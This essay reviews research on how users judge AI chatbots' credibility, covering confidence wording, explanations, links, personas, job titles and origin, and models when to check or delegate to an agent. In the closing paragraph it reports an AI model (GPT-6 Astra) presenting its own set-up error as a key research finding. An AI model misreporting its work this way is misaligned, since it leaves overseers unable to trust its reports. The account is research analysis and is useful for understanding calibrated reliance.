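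Explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, including the wrong ones, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people deal with AI errors. The participants also rated responses with explanations as better and asked fewer follow-up questions about them. A language model can explain a wrong answer as readily as a right one, so the mere presence of an explanation should hardly affect whether people believe the answer. A man with a cold who reads that his decongestant "acts mainly in the nose" has a reason to believe it is safe, but he can't check that reason any more easily than the answer itself.

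Inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers. Unlike most cues, this one has some logical validity. Two contradictory statements cannot both be true, so an inconsistency is a good reason to doubt an answer. However, the error may be in a side detail that doesn't affect the answer, and the cue only helps users who notice the contradiction. An explanation can also be consistent and wrong throughout, so a lack of inconsistencies is a poor reason to believe an answer.

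Clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources help because they make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

That benefit depends on people opening the links. In an experiment on health advice, reported in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), 38 of 57 participants opened no links, although each of the chatbot's three answers included two. One participant who had not checked the links was satisfied with the chatbot partly because it had "pasted source links". *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. It also mentions *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal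 court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted judicial decisions that an AI system had invented. A language model can produce something that looks like a citation as easily as it produces fluent prose, so the informative cue is whether the source exists and supports the answer.

Explanations don't always make a system seem more intelligent. In the Reddit experiment by Mao and colleagues, half of the 270 participants were shown a panel headed "Why this analysis", which briefly explained the assistant's output. They rated the assistant as no more intelligent than the other participants did. They rated it as slightly more benevolent, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of effects tested. About a quarter of those shown the panel later said that the assistant had given no explanation. These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues,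 who measured whether people relied on particular answers, because an explanation may make an answer more convincing without changing what people think of the system.

### Friendliness and human likeness

In the remaining *REL-A.I.* experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared two agents that expressed certainty in the same ways, but one began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" On average, the greetings raised ratings of warmth by 33%, competence by 8% and human likeness by 5%, but raised reliance by only 1.7%. The higher competence ratings were an error, because a greeting is not evidence that an agent is better at geography.

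The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure of 30% more reliance on models that people perceive as more competent. This comes from grouping players by how their perceptions of the greeting agent differed and comparing reliance between the groups. Players were not randomly assigned to these groups, and they rated the agent after the game, so some may have rated it highly because they had relied on it. The figure therefore shows that perceived competence and reliance are correlated, but not that a designer could raise reliance by 30% with a greeting.

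People who seem warm to others tend to seem less competent. Zhou and colleagues did not find this trade-off for their agents, whose warmth and competence ratings both rose. Friendliness may therefore be more attractive to chatbot designers than to human professionals such as surgeons.

It isn't clear that seeming human makes a chatbot seem competent. Participants in an experiment by Mao and colleagues rated the assistant 5.40 out of 7 on average for ability but only 2.61 for human likeness, so most of them evidently thought it could be capable without being like a person. Human likeness was associated with perceived benevolence, but the researchers found no reliable link with perceived ability or integrity (being honest and principled). If human likeness has an effect of its own, it is probably on whether people think the system means them well.

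Degachi and colleagues compared two complete personas by having participants read a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health with either a scientific or a friendly chatbot. The scientific one used statistics and technical terms, while the friendly one used jokes and emojis. Both gave the same facts, and one of the three answers in each version contained an error that participants could have caught by checking the linked sources. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions about what they had read.

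Degachi and colleagues expected the scientific persona to seem more competent and the friendly one more benevolent, but found neither effect. On scales from 3 to 15, the scientific and friendly chatbots averaged 11.39 and 11.45 for competence, and 10.64 and 10.10 for benevolence, respectively. The persona made no detectable difference to reliance or accuracy either. In a separate check, other participants described the scientific version as a health expert in 28 of 42 instances and the friendly version in only 11 of 44, so people do seem to notice such personas. But they may recognise that a chatbot is playing an expert without believing that it is one. The main experiment had only 57 participants, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

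The researchers did find that people loaded the source pages more often with the friendly chatbot. If the effect is real, it matters because the sources contained the correct information. But most participants never loaded a page, and four loaded pages more than 20 times. The researchers used a Poisson model, which in its simple form assumes that counts vary much less than these did, so a few unusually active people may account for much of the result.

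### Job titles

Companies commonly call their chatbots "assistants" to make them seem helpful. *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) compared this title with more senior ones in three experiments. Participants read a short description of a chatbot, identical in both versions except for the title, and rated their willingness to use the chatbot on a seven-point scale without trying it.

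| Scenario | People | Willingness to use, junior title | Willingness to use, senior title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 307 | 5.14 ("task assistant") | 5.46 ("task manager") |
| Tutoring | 300 | 5.22 ("teaching assistant") | 5.54 ("teacher") |
| Improving a credit score | 308 | 5.02 ("credit assistant") | 4.63 ("credit analyst") |

Yanit attributes the reversal to the stakes. When the stakes are low, a senior title makes the chatbot seem more human-like and therefore more competent. When they are high, people feel threatened by a high-status machine, so they see it as less human-like and less competent.

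The evidence for this explanation is thin. The scenarios differed in subject as well as in stakes, and people in a preliminary study had rated the stakes of the credit scenario only about half a point higher than those of the tutoring scenario (5.44 against 4.98 out of 7). All three differences in willingness were only just statistically significant. The link between human likeness and competence also comes partly from overlap in the questionnaire, where being "capable of thinking" counts towards human likeness and feeling "intelligent" counts towards competence. This overlap may be why Yanit found a link between human likeness and competence, while Mao and colleagues, who held perceived intelligence constant, found almost no link between human likeness and ability.

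An AI's job title can also affect how honest it seems. People rated an AI called a "credit analyst" as riskier than one called a "credit assistant", on a scale that included whether the AI would exploit them, perhaps because someone who wants a better credit score may reasonably wonder whom an analyst works for.

A chatbot's title is weak evidence of its competence. Yanit points to two therapy chatbots with nearly identical functions, one sold as a "coach" and the other as a "psychologist". Yanit suggests that developers may even gain more from choosing a good title than from spending large sums to make their AI seem more capable, although this raises an ethical problem if the AI makes mistakes. Titles fail Spence's condition completely, because a title costs the maker of a bad chatbot no more than the maker of a good one.

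### Who made it and who stands behind it

A system's origin is harder to change than its title, so it could in principle be a better cue. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested the effect of origin on 403 American adults. Half read about a new American model called DiscoveryAI, and the other half about a new Chinese model called ZhengheAI. They then debated either government surveillance or the effects of social media with the model for three rounds. In fact, everyone debated GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against their stated views.

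Labeling the model as Chinese lowered its perceived honesty but not its perceived competence. Before the debate, people who expected a Chinese model reported about a quarter of a standard deviation less "human-like trust", a measure that combines benevolence and integrity, than people who expected an American one. The two groups trusted the model's functionality almost equally, and the data were 20 times more likely if the label had no effect on that trust than if it had one.

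The label also had no reliable effect on how far people's opinions moved towards the model's side. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 was full agreement with that side, the average rose from 25.4 to 35.8. Some of this rise may not be due to persuasion. The study had no group that skipped the debate, and everyone started on one side of the scale, with more room to move towards the model's position than away from it. These limitations would apply equally to both labels, so they do not explain why the label made no reliable difference.

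In 1951, Hovland and Weiss found a large overall effect of naming a source, with *Pravda* among the sources. The topics may explain part of the contrast. A student who read that an atomic submarine was practicable had little besides the source to judge the claim by, whereas anyone can weigh an argument about whether social media makes people stupid. If so, the source might matter more to the man with the cold, who cannot judge a claim about drug interactions for himself. Liu and colleagues did not test such factual advice.

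A system can also gain credibility from the organisation that offers it, such as an airline, hospital or employer. Blanchard and colleagues say researchers have paid little attention to how a branded interface affects users' judgement. None of the 18 studies in their main table varied whose name was on the system. Blanchard and colleagues also argue that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted encourages users to treat its output as checked, which would counteract any warning the same organisation displays.

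An organisation's backing could still be a valid cue if the organisation pays for mistakes, because backing a bad system would then cost it more than backing a good one. Courts and regulators have begun to impose such costs. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline tried to treat its chatbot as a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal made the company answer for the misleading information the chatbot had given. The US Federal Trade Commission required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. These cases give organisations a reason to be careful, but they arose because well-known or confidently advertised systems had fallen short. Blanchard and colleagues' review leaves open whether chatbots backed by an organisation are right more often than others.

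### What people question in real conversations

Outside experiments, which can isolate a single cue, people meet many cues at once and have their own reasons for asking. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations with chatbots. In 368,644 of them, a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model labelled 28.7% of these replies as checking the answer, for example by asking for a source, or challenging it, for example by offering a correction. In the rest, the user carried on without doing either. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of the "checking" labels and 92% of a sample of the "challenging" ones.

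The cue that worked best for Kim and colleagues was rare in these conversations. Only 1.33% of the chatbots' answers contained a web address, while 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another authority. The software that detected these appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time in a small check, which would reduce the ratio from 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Some links may also have disappeared when people exported or shared the conversations. Even if the gap were much smaller, chatbots would still often have claimed support that users couldn't directly inspect. When an answer begins "according to medical guidance", a user may think someone has checked it, even though only the chatbot has said that the guidance exists.

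Users were more likely to check and challenge answers that appealed to authority or included links. This doesn't mean that citing an authority makes people suspicious. Chatbots may cite authorities more on disputed topics, where users would question the answers anyway, and Biswas and Lin could only partly adjust for topic.

Uncertain wording had a much smaller association with scrutiny in real conversations than *REL-A.I.* might suggest. In the trivia game, it reduced reliance on law answers from 83.3% to 7.3%. In real conversations, it raised the rate of checking, relative to carrying on, by a factor of only 1.10, and the rate of challenging by a factor of 1.04. These results measure different things. Players in the game had to choose without seeing an answer, whereas a chatbot user sees a full answer, may be used to cautious phrases, and can have doubts without typing them. Still, the comparison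 suggests that the game exaggerates how much wording alone affects people in ordinary use.

The topic, the kind of request and the stage of the conversation together predicted users' behaviour better than the features of the answer did, but both sets of predictors were weak. They scored 0.592 and 0.551 respectively, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Scrutiny was also concentrated in some conversations. Among those with at least five checkable exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had a scrutiny rate of about 71% or more. These highly sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%), perhaps because errors are easier to notice in a program that doesn't run than in a mediocre paragraph.

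Biswas and Lin did not measure accuracy, so these records cannot show whether people questioned correct or incorrect answers. The records also do not show who opened a link or looked elsewhere.

### Which cues go with accuracy

A cue can be useful because it tends to appear with correct answers or because it helps the user check which answers are correct. Links to sources mostly help in the second way, since a link to an irrelevant page looks the same as a link to a good one until someone opens it. The table sorts the cues by the evidence for each kind of use.

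| Cue | Effect on people | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracks accuracy** | | |
| Wording matched to the model's internal confidence | Confidence in answers becomes more accurate | Follows the model's own estimate, which is better than users' |
| Links to sources | More reliance on right answers, less on wrong ones | Allows a check, if users open them |
| Contradictions in an explanation | Less reliance on wrong answers | At least one statement must be false |
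| **Does not track accuracy, or barely does** | | |
| Certain wording as models ordinarily use it | Much more reliance in a game; higher perceived competence | Weak or absent in tests of stated confidence |
| Presence of an explanation | More reliance on right and wrong answers alike | A model can explain either |
| Greeting or persona | Greetings raise perceived warmth and, slightly, competence; a friendly persona seemed friendlier than a scientific one, with no clear difference in perceived competence | Designers can change it without changing an answer |
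| Job title | Small effects on willingness to use, in both directions | Same as for greetings |
| **Untested** | | |
| National origin | Lower perceived honesty for a Chinese label; no clear effect on persuasion | Both labels concealed the same model |
| An organisation's backing | Little direct evidence | Might be valid where mistakes are costly |
| Appeal to an authority without a link | Goes with more questions from users | Nobody compared it with accuracy |

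Greetings, personas and titles are in the second group because they are easy to change, not because of a survey of the market. Chatbots called "teacher" might be slightly better than those called "teaching assistant", but the name would stop indicating quality once the makers of the worse ones changed it. Makers cannot as easily change what they say about origin and backing without lying, so a survey of those cues would be more useful. It would need to compare many systems on the same questions, including some whose answers users cannot check for themselves.

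## How credibility reduces a user's uncertainty

When the chatbot tells the man with the cold that the decongestant is safe, he may be unsure whether the answer is right. He may also be unsure how often the chatbot answers such questions correctly and what it will do next, such as whether it would change its advice if he typed in his latest blood pressure reading.

A user can be unsure how accurate a chatbot is, whether a particular answer is right, or how the chatbot will respond, and resolving one of these uncertainties can leave the others in place. A researcher who has tested a chatbot on thousands of drug questions and found it right 60% of the time knows almost exactly how accurate it is on such questions, but has little idea whether its next answer will be right. A man with a question about a decongestant could settle it by calling a pharmacist, but he would learn very little about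 the chatbot in general. If the chatbot answered every medical question by telling people to see a doctor, he could predict its response perfectly and still be as unsure about the decongestant as before.

A credible appearance can help a user most in judging how good a system is overall. If a chatbot has a deserved reputation for getting 90% of drug questions right, a user can reasonably be 90% sure of any one answer. But the reputation applies equally to every answer, so it can't help the user find the 10% that are wrong. That requires a cue that differs between right and wrong answers, such as wording that matches the model's internal confidence.

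Appearances are least useful for predicting what the chatbot will do next. A polite chatbot will probably stay polite, but users can't tell from its politeness when it will make a mistake, and the company may change the underlying model overnight. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), a study of people's relationships with AI companions, uses "structural uncertainty" to mean doubt about the technology and organisations that sustain these relationships.

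*How to Manage Output Uncertainty* (Zhang and Hußmann, 2021) argues that the real problem for people who use AI is uncertainty about the output, and that the system's complexity and opacity only contribute to it. The man with the cold, for example, doesn't need to know how a language model works if he can find out whether to take the tablet. He can't find that out tonight, so he has to judge the answer by what he believes about the chatbot.

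### Trust in place of supervision

Drawing on the organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer, Lee and See argue that trust "supplants supervision" when direct observation is impractical, and that it serves as a rule of thumb for making choices under uncertainty. Their example is organisations that were replacing fixed procedures with self-directed teams, where managers can't check everyone's work against a protocol and so depend on expectations about what their colleagues can do. Operators of complex automation are in a similar position, because they can't fully understand the machine and no procedure covers every situation that will arise.

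If this is right, trust should matter less where something else keeps uncertainty low. Lee and See cite a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents. The Americans were more trusting of people in general and considered reputation more important, while the Japanese placed more value on dealing with people they had personal relationships with. One explanation is that stable, mutually committed relationships make dealings less uncertain, so people rely less on trust. A new chatbot user has no such relationship with the chatbot or its maker, so reputation matters more.

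Lee and See also write that trust reduces uncertainty about how others will respond, which is different from helping people choose. Once the man decides to trust the chatbot, he knows what he will do tonight, but the decongestant is as likely to harm him as before. Trust may even keep him from learning how good the chatbot is, because he would have learned that by checking its answers.

Some people who trust automation readily still check it. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

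### Getting to know a stranger

The communication researchers Charles Berger and Richard Calabrese proposed uncertainty reduction theory in 1975 to explain what happens when strangers first talk. According to the theory, people dislike being unable to predict or explain a stranger's behaviour, so they look for information. They may watch the stranger, ask other people about them or question them directly. As they become less uncertain, they tend to like the stranger more and look for less information.

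A user can apply all three strategies to a chatbot by watching how it answers, asking a friend about it or asking it about itself. But the theory also implies a danger. People look for information because they feel uncertain, so if a confident tone removes that feeling, the user may stop looking before learning anything.

The communication researcher Dale Brashers later pointed out that more information can also make a person less certain. If the chatbot told the man that some decongestants raise blood pressure and asked which tablets he took, he would be better informed but would probably feel less sure than before.

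Liu (2021), in *In AI We Trust?*, applied the theory to machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from data instead of following rules that people wrote. These rules are often unintelligible, so users might be more uncertain about decisions based on them. In an online experiment, 491 people used a website that Liu presented as a decision-making AI. Liu varied three things:

- whether people had supposedly written the system's rules or the machine had learned them
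- whether the system gave no explanation, a placebo explanation (one that looks like an explanation but doesn't inform) or a real one
- whether its task was to detect fake news or to assess personality

The experiment had twelve combinations of conditions, with about 41 people in each. People felt less social presence, the sense of dealing with another social being, with the supposed machine-learning system. Lower social presence was associated with more uncertainty and less trust. Transparency reduced uncertainty and increased trust, although it worked differently for the two kinds of system.

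These results support the idea that people trust a system more when they feel less uncertain about it. But Liu randomly assigned only the descriptions and explanations, so the experiment is weaker evidence that feelings of social presence and uncertainty affected trust.

The measure of uncertainty also limits what the experiment can show. *Trust in AI*, by Aquilino, Bisconti and Marchetti, describes plans for further experiments with the same measure and lists its six questions. They include one about how confident people were in predicting the system's judgements and another that reads, "How well did you feel you know this system?" None requires a prediction that researchers could check, so someone who felt sure they understood the system but completely misunderstood it would score as having very little uncertainty.

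A later experiment found a similar pattern in job interviews. Liu, Wei and colleagues, in *Speech production under uncertainty*, gave 134 students an online mock interview and told them that a human recruiter, an AI system or an AI system with a humanlike interface would evaluate it. Students reported more uncertainty and less social presence with the AI than with the human, and they spoke faster. Again, the study measured how uncertain people felt, not whether they could predict a human recruiter's judgement any better than an AI's.

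### Feeling surer and being better informed

A person can feel surer without being better informed, or be better informed without feeling surer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports both in the same experiment. In it, 27 people worked on visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They could revise their answer each time, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

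| Stage | Answers right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made participants more accurate but not more confident. The explanation raised their confidence slightly, by a fifth of a point, without improving their accuracy.

Explanations do sometimes inform people. In another of the experiments, 80 people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right, which was better than the AI alone. The group with explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, still less than half, compared with 27.5% for the answer-only group. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best kind of support depends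 on the task. This is probably because readers can check a verbal argument line by line, but find it harder to check a written account of a visual pattern against the picture.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on moves in a board game, access to the board improved all four measures of decision quality but made no clear difference to how confident the AI seemed.

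Without a test of people's knowledge, it is harder to tell whether they feel less uncertain because they understand more or because they have been reassured. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* reports a randomised trial in which some surgical patients received a structured explanation of AI-related information and others received general supportive communication. Patients in the first group were told that the information could be uncertain and which professionals were responsible for interpreting it. Their uncertainty was lower than the other group's by about two and a half standard deviations, an unusually large effect. The researchers think this probably reflects better understanding and not simple reassurance. The content of the explanation makes that plausible, but patients can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand it.

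### A false but reassuring endorsement

Suppose that two people are about to use a system that is right 60% of the time. User A has heard that it is excellent, and user B has heard nothing about it. A Beta distribution can represent what each of them believes. It spreads a person's belief over all the success rates the system might have, from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). Two numbers, a and b, set its shape, and they work like running tallies. Each right answer the person sees adds 1 to a, and each wrong answer adds 1 to b. The person's estimate of the success rate is the mean:

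mean = a / (a + b)

The standard deviation measures how far the person's belief spreads around that estimate, so a smaller one means that the person is surer:

standard deviation = √[ab / ((a + b)² × (a + b + 1))]

User B starts at Beta(1,1), which treats every success rate as equally likely. Because of the endorsement, user A starts at Beta(9,1), which is what B would have after seeing eight right answers and no wrong ones. Both users then see the system get six answers right and four wrong.

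| User | Before the ten answers | After the ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| A, who has heard it is excellent | Beta(9,1): mean 0.90, standard deviation 0.09 | Beta(15,5): mean 0.75, standard deviation 0.09 |
| B, who has heard nothing | Beta(1,1): mean 0.50, standard deviation 0.29 | Beta(7,5): mean 0.58, standard deviation 0.14 |

A ends up more certain than B but further from the truth. A's estimate is 15 percentage points too high, while B's is less than two points too low. A puts the chance that the system's success rate is 60% or lower at 7%, and B puts it at 53%. If each of them had to believe the system was right at least 70% of the time before using it, A would use it and B wouldn't.

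This system's most likely score is six right answers in ten, but it has about a 17% chance of getting four or fewer right. In that case A ends up closer to the truth than B, because the exaggerated endorsement offsets the bad luck.

Real people may not update their beliefs like this. Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, gave people automation that was 75% reliable but told some it was 90% reliable and others 60%. At first, people expected what they had been told. After the first day, those who had heard the high figure no longer overestimated the automation's reliability. Those who had heard the low figure kept underestimating it throughout both experiments, which lasted two and four days. The Beta calculation doesn't explain this difference, because equally strong reputations that are 15 points too high and 15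 points too low should fade at the same rate. Perhaps people notice failures more than successes. The false figures had little effect on how much people used the automation.

The calculation also assumes that A and B can tell which answers are right. The man with the cold often can't, and without that information ten more answers should leave A at 0.90 and B at 0.50. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens with and without feedback. Participants answered difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for one of the answers. An earlier group had answered only 47% of the questions correctly, so most participants probably couldn't judge the assistant's answers themselves.

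When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant 67% of the time if it had a record of being right and 21% of the time if it had a record of being wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two kinds of assistant as equally persuasive. Unlike ordinary chatbots, these assistants had instructions to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was correct. But the comparison suggests that people can't be expected to recognize a false reputation just by talking to the system for longer.

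### Whether credibility only hides uncertainty

One could object that credibility hides uncertainty without reducing it. Deciding that a chatbot is credible does not make its answer more likely to be right, but it makes the user less likely to check. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) similarly argues that people can trust a system without understanding it accurately, and that a chatbot's conversational form can mask its uncertainty and errors. As a result, the paper argues, people often trust chatbots more, and sooner, than industrial automation, and their trust is less well calibrated.

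This objection is right about cues that are unrelated to accuracy, such as a friendly greeting. But if it applied to every kind of credibility, it would also rule out the results of a thorough test, because no evidence about a system changes whether a particular answer is right. Evidence changes what a user can reasonably believe about the answer, and a valid reputation is evidence of this kind.

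A valid reputation can also save a lot of testing. If the system in the example really is right 90% of the time, A's estimate is correct from the start. B would have to check about 13 answers, with the system performing as expected, to become as sure as A was at the beginning, and B's estimate would still be about five percentage points too low. There is some evidence that accurate information helps real users in this way. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* cites earlier research in which operators trusted an automated system more appropriately when they had learned how reliable it was. Operators without this information tended to have unrealistic expectations.

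A false endorsement can feel just as reassuring as a true one. Users need some effort to find out whether anyone has tested the system on similar questions, but much less than they would need to check the answers themselves. It is also safer for the man with the cold, who should not test the chatbot's advice on drug interactions by taking the drugs.

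## How users decide whether a system should assist or replace them

A user who has judged how good a system is still has to decide whether and how to use it. An accountant preparing a client's tax return, for example, can fill it in by hand. She can also have an AI agent (a language model that carries out a series of steps with other software) draft the return and check the draft herself, in which case the system assists her. Or she can delegate the return to the agent without checking it, in which case the system replaces her for that task.

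Whether a user has an AI agent help with her tax return or prepare it for her depends only partly on how competent she thinks the agent is. It also depends on how well she thinks she would do the return herself, how serious a mistake would be, and how much work it would take to check a draft. She may think highly of the agent and still work alone because she thinks she would do better.

The man with the cold can't check the chatbot's answer before morning, so he must either follow it or use his own judgement, which might mean going without the tablet. If he thinks he knows nothing about drugs, he may follow the chatbot even if it has only slightly impressed him.

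### Trust and self-confidence

In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how operators of a simulated industrial process chose between manual and automatic control. According to Lee and See, operators tended to work manually when they were confident in themselves and had little trust in the automation, and tended to use the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. An equation modeling their reliance on the automation over time accounted for 60% to 86% of its variation. It also showed that reliance had inertia, so the operators probably weren't weighing their self-confidence against their trust afresh at every moment.

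Trust and self-confidence were independent of each other in this research. A change in users' self-confidence can therefore change their choice without changing how competent the system seems to them. A company could gain users for its agent by making the agent seem more competent or by making people doubt their own ability.

Other studies that Lee and See describe fit this account, though some have other explanations. When a navigation aid made errors, drivers' trust and reliance fell further in a familiar city, where they were confident they could find their own way, than in an unfamiliar one. Students had more self-confidence than pilots and were less inclined to give tasks to automation, but the pilots were also more used to automation. In a 1993 experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that performed exactly as well as they did. The researchers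 had based the system's performance on the participants' own behaviour.

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested how reliance on AI is affected by the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who perform poorly at a task overestimate how well they have done. They had 249 people answer multiple-choice logic questions about short passages, with advice from an AI system. Participants who overestimated themselves relied significantly less on the AI than the others, and this underreliance made their results worse than they could have been. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be overconfident, so some other trait, such as stubbornness, might explain part of the difference.

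In a study by He and colleagues, some participants received a tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained why their wrong choices were wrong. They became much better at judging their own performance. It is less clear whether they also relied on the AI more appropriately, because the abstract describes the tutorial as highly effective for people who had overestimated themselves, while the introduction describes the overall improvement in reliance and performance as limited and not statistically significant. Explaining the AI's advice had no obvious benefit.

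The tutorial gave people who had underestimated themselves a more accurate view of their own ability, but their reliance became less appropriate and their performance fell. He et al. suggest that it may have given them an illusion of superiority over the AI. Underestimating themselves had probably helped them before the tutorial, because people who undervalue their own answers accept more advice, which improves their performance when the advice is better than the answers it replaces. Correcting users' view of their own ability can therefore make their reliance less appropriate if they still misjudge the AI's ability.

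The experiment is from 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. If the finding still holds, it matters more now, because people who wrongly prefer their own work lose more when the AI's work is better.

### What each option costs

Suppose that a mistake in some task costs 500. A user who works alone spends time worth 20 and makes a mistake 10% of the time. If she uses the system, checking its answer costs 8 and catches 60% of its mistakes, which she then corrects for free. Delegating costs nothing up front. If the system makes a mistake with probability *p*, the expected costs are:

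- working alone: 20 + 0.1 × 500 = 70
- using the system and checking: 8 + 0.4 × *p* × 500 = 8 + 200*p*
- delegating without checking: 500*p*

Delegating costs less than checking if the system's error rate, *p*, is below about 2.7%, and checking costs less than working alone if *p* is below 31%. The user doesn't know *p*, so she has to choose based on what she believes it is. The table shows her choice for four different beliefs, and what each choice would actually cost if the true error rate were 15%.

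| Believed error rate | Expected cost alone | Expected cost with checking | Expected cost of delegating | Her choice | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70 | 12 | 10 | Delegate | 75 |
| 3% | 70 | 14 | 15 | Check | 38 |
| 15% | 70 | 38 | 75 | Check | 38 |
| 35% | 70 | 78 | 175 | Work alone | 70 |

A user who lowers her estimate of the chance of an error from 3% to 2% stops checking the system's answers, which takes her from the best option to the worst. She expects this to save 2, but it leaves her 37 worse off. A slightly more polished answer might be enough to lower her estimate that far. The user who puts the chance at 35% makes the opposite mistake by working alone, at a cost of 70, when using the system and checking it would have cost her 38.

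Many wrong estimates of the error rate do no harm, though, because they lead to the same choice as an accurate one. In this example, anyone who puts the rate between 2.7% and 31% will check, which is the right choice, so a user who believes it is 5% does as well as one who believes it is 30%.

Asking only whether the system is better than the user would also be a mistake. She errs 10% of the time and the system 15%, but when she checks its work, only 6% of the answers are still wrong, and she has spent 8 instead of 20.

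If she can't check, as the man with the cold can't, delegating is better than working alone for any error rate below 14%. Some researchers whom Lee and See cite propose giving automation final authority over decisions in time-critical situations, where people may not have time to turn it on, let alone check it.

Even for one user and one kind of task, whether a system is good enough to replace the user depends on the cost of a mistake. Delegating is better than checking when the system's error rate is below a threshold, which is the cost of a check divided by the product of the share of mistakes it catches and the cost of a mistake. Here that is 8 / (0.6 × 500), or about 2.7%. If a mistake costs only 50, the threshold rises to about 27%. The same system, with its 15% error rate, is then worth delegating to, at an expected cost of 7.5, compared with 11 for checking and 25 for working alone.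 If a mistake costs 5,000, the threshold falls to about 0.27%, far below the system's error rate.

Self-confidence affects a user's estimates of both her own error rate and her ability to check the system's work. A user who thinks she errs only 2% of the time will put the cost of working alone at 30, when it is really 70. She will then refuse help from any system whose error rate she believes to be above 11%, including this one. This is the underreliance that He and colleagues found. She may also misjudge how good she is at checking. Someone who thinks she would err 20% of the time alone, and would catch only 10% of the system's mistakes, will estimate a slightly lower cost for delegating than for checking, even if she knows that the system errs 15% of the time. A novice who doubts her own judgement could therefore choose to delegate without finding the system especially credible.

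How much users stand to lose from a mistake also depends on who gets the blame. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump. Some could delegate to an automatic controller, and others to what they thought was another operator but was really the same controller. Trust was more closely related to delegation when people thought they were dealing with a machine. The researchers suggest that operators may have felt that they kept the final responsibility when they delegated to a machine but shared it when they delegated to a person. If so, they had more to lose from a mistake by the machine. The worker who told Shoshana Zuboff that following the computer removed his responsibility would have felt he had less to lose, and so would have delegated more readily than the consequences for his employer justified.

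### How much a check is worth

In the example, a user who checks the system's work does better than either the user or the system alone, but experiments often find otherwise. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) cites a 2024 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone, although results varied by task. Similarly, according to He and colleagues, the AI alone did much better than the person and the AI together in most earlier experiments.

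One reason may be that people who check answers can change right ones to wrong ones. The example assumes that the user never does this. If she did it to 10% of the system's right answers, checking would cost 80.5 instead of 38, which is more than delegating or working alone. Above about 7.5%, she would do better on her own. A confident user is probably more likely to overrule right answers, so overconfidence can be harmful even after she has accepted help.

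Users catch fewer of a system's mistakes when they are also doing other work. Lee and See report that people who monitored highly reliable automation alongside several other tasks tended to trust it too much and missed failures. When monitoring was their only task, they caught almost all of them. Researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with experienced pilots, and again with infrequent faults. People who use an agent to save time usually want that time for other work, so they may miss its mistakes.

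Monitoring less can be reasonable, however. Lee and See mention the view that operators may be weighing the effort of monitoring against the probability of a failure. A user who correctly believes that the error rate in the example is 1% should stop checking.

Checking may also become harder as systems improve. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports that a new Claude model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. They are probably harder to spot too. If the user in the example caught 20% of the mistakes instead of 60%, checking would cost 68, barely less than the 70 for working alone. The threshold for delegating would rise to 8%, because a check that catches so few mistakes is worthwhile only if mistakes are common. Better systems could therefore lead people to delegate sooner, both because the systems make fewer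 mistakes and because checking is less useful.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes what happened when the research group Epoch AI gave AI models tasks from its own work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too small a budget of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A casual reader of the conclusion would have seen an interesting result, and would have had to look at the set-up to find the mistake.

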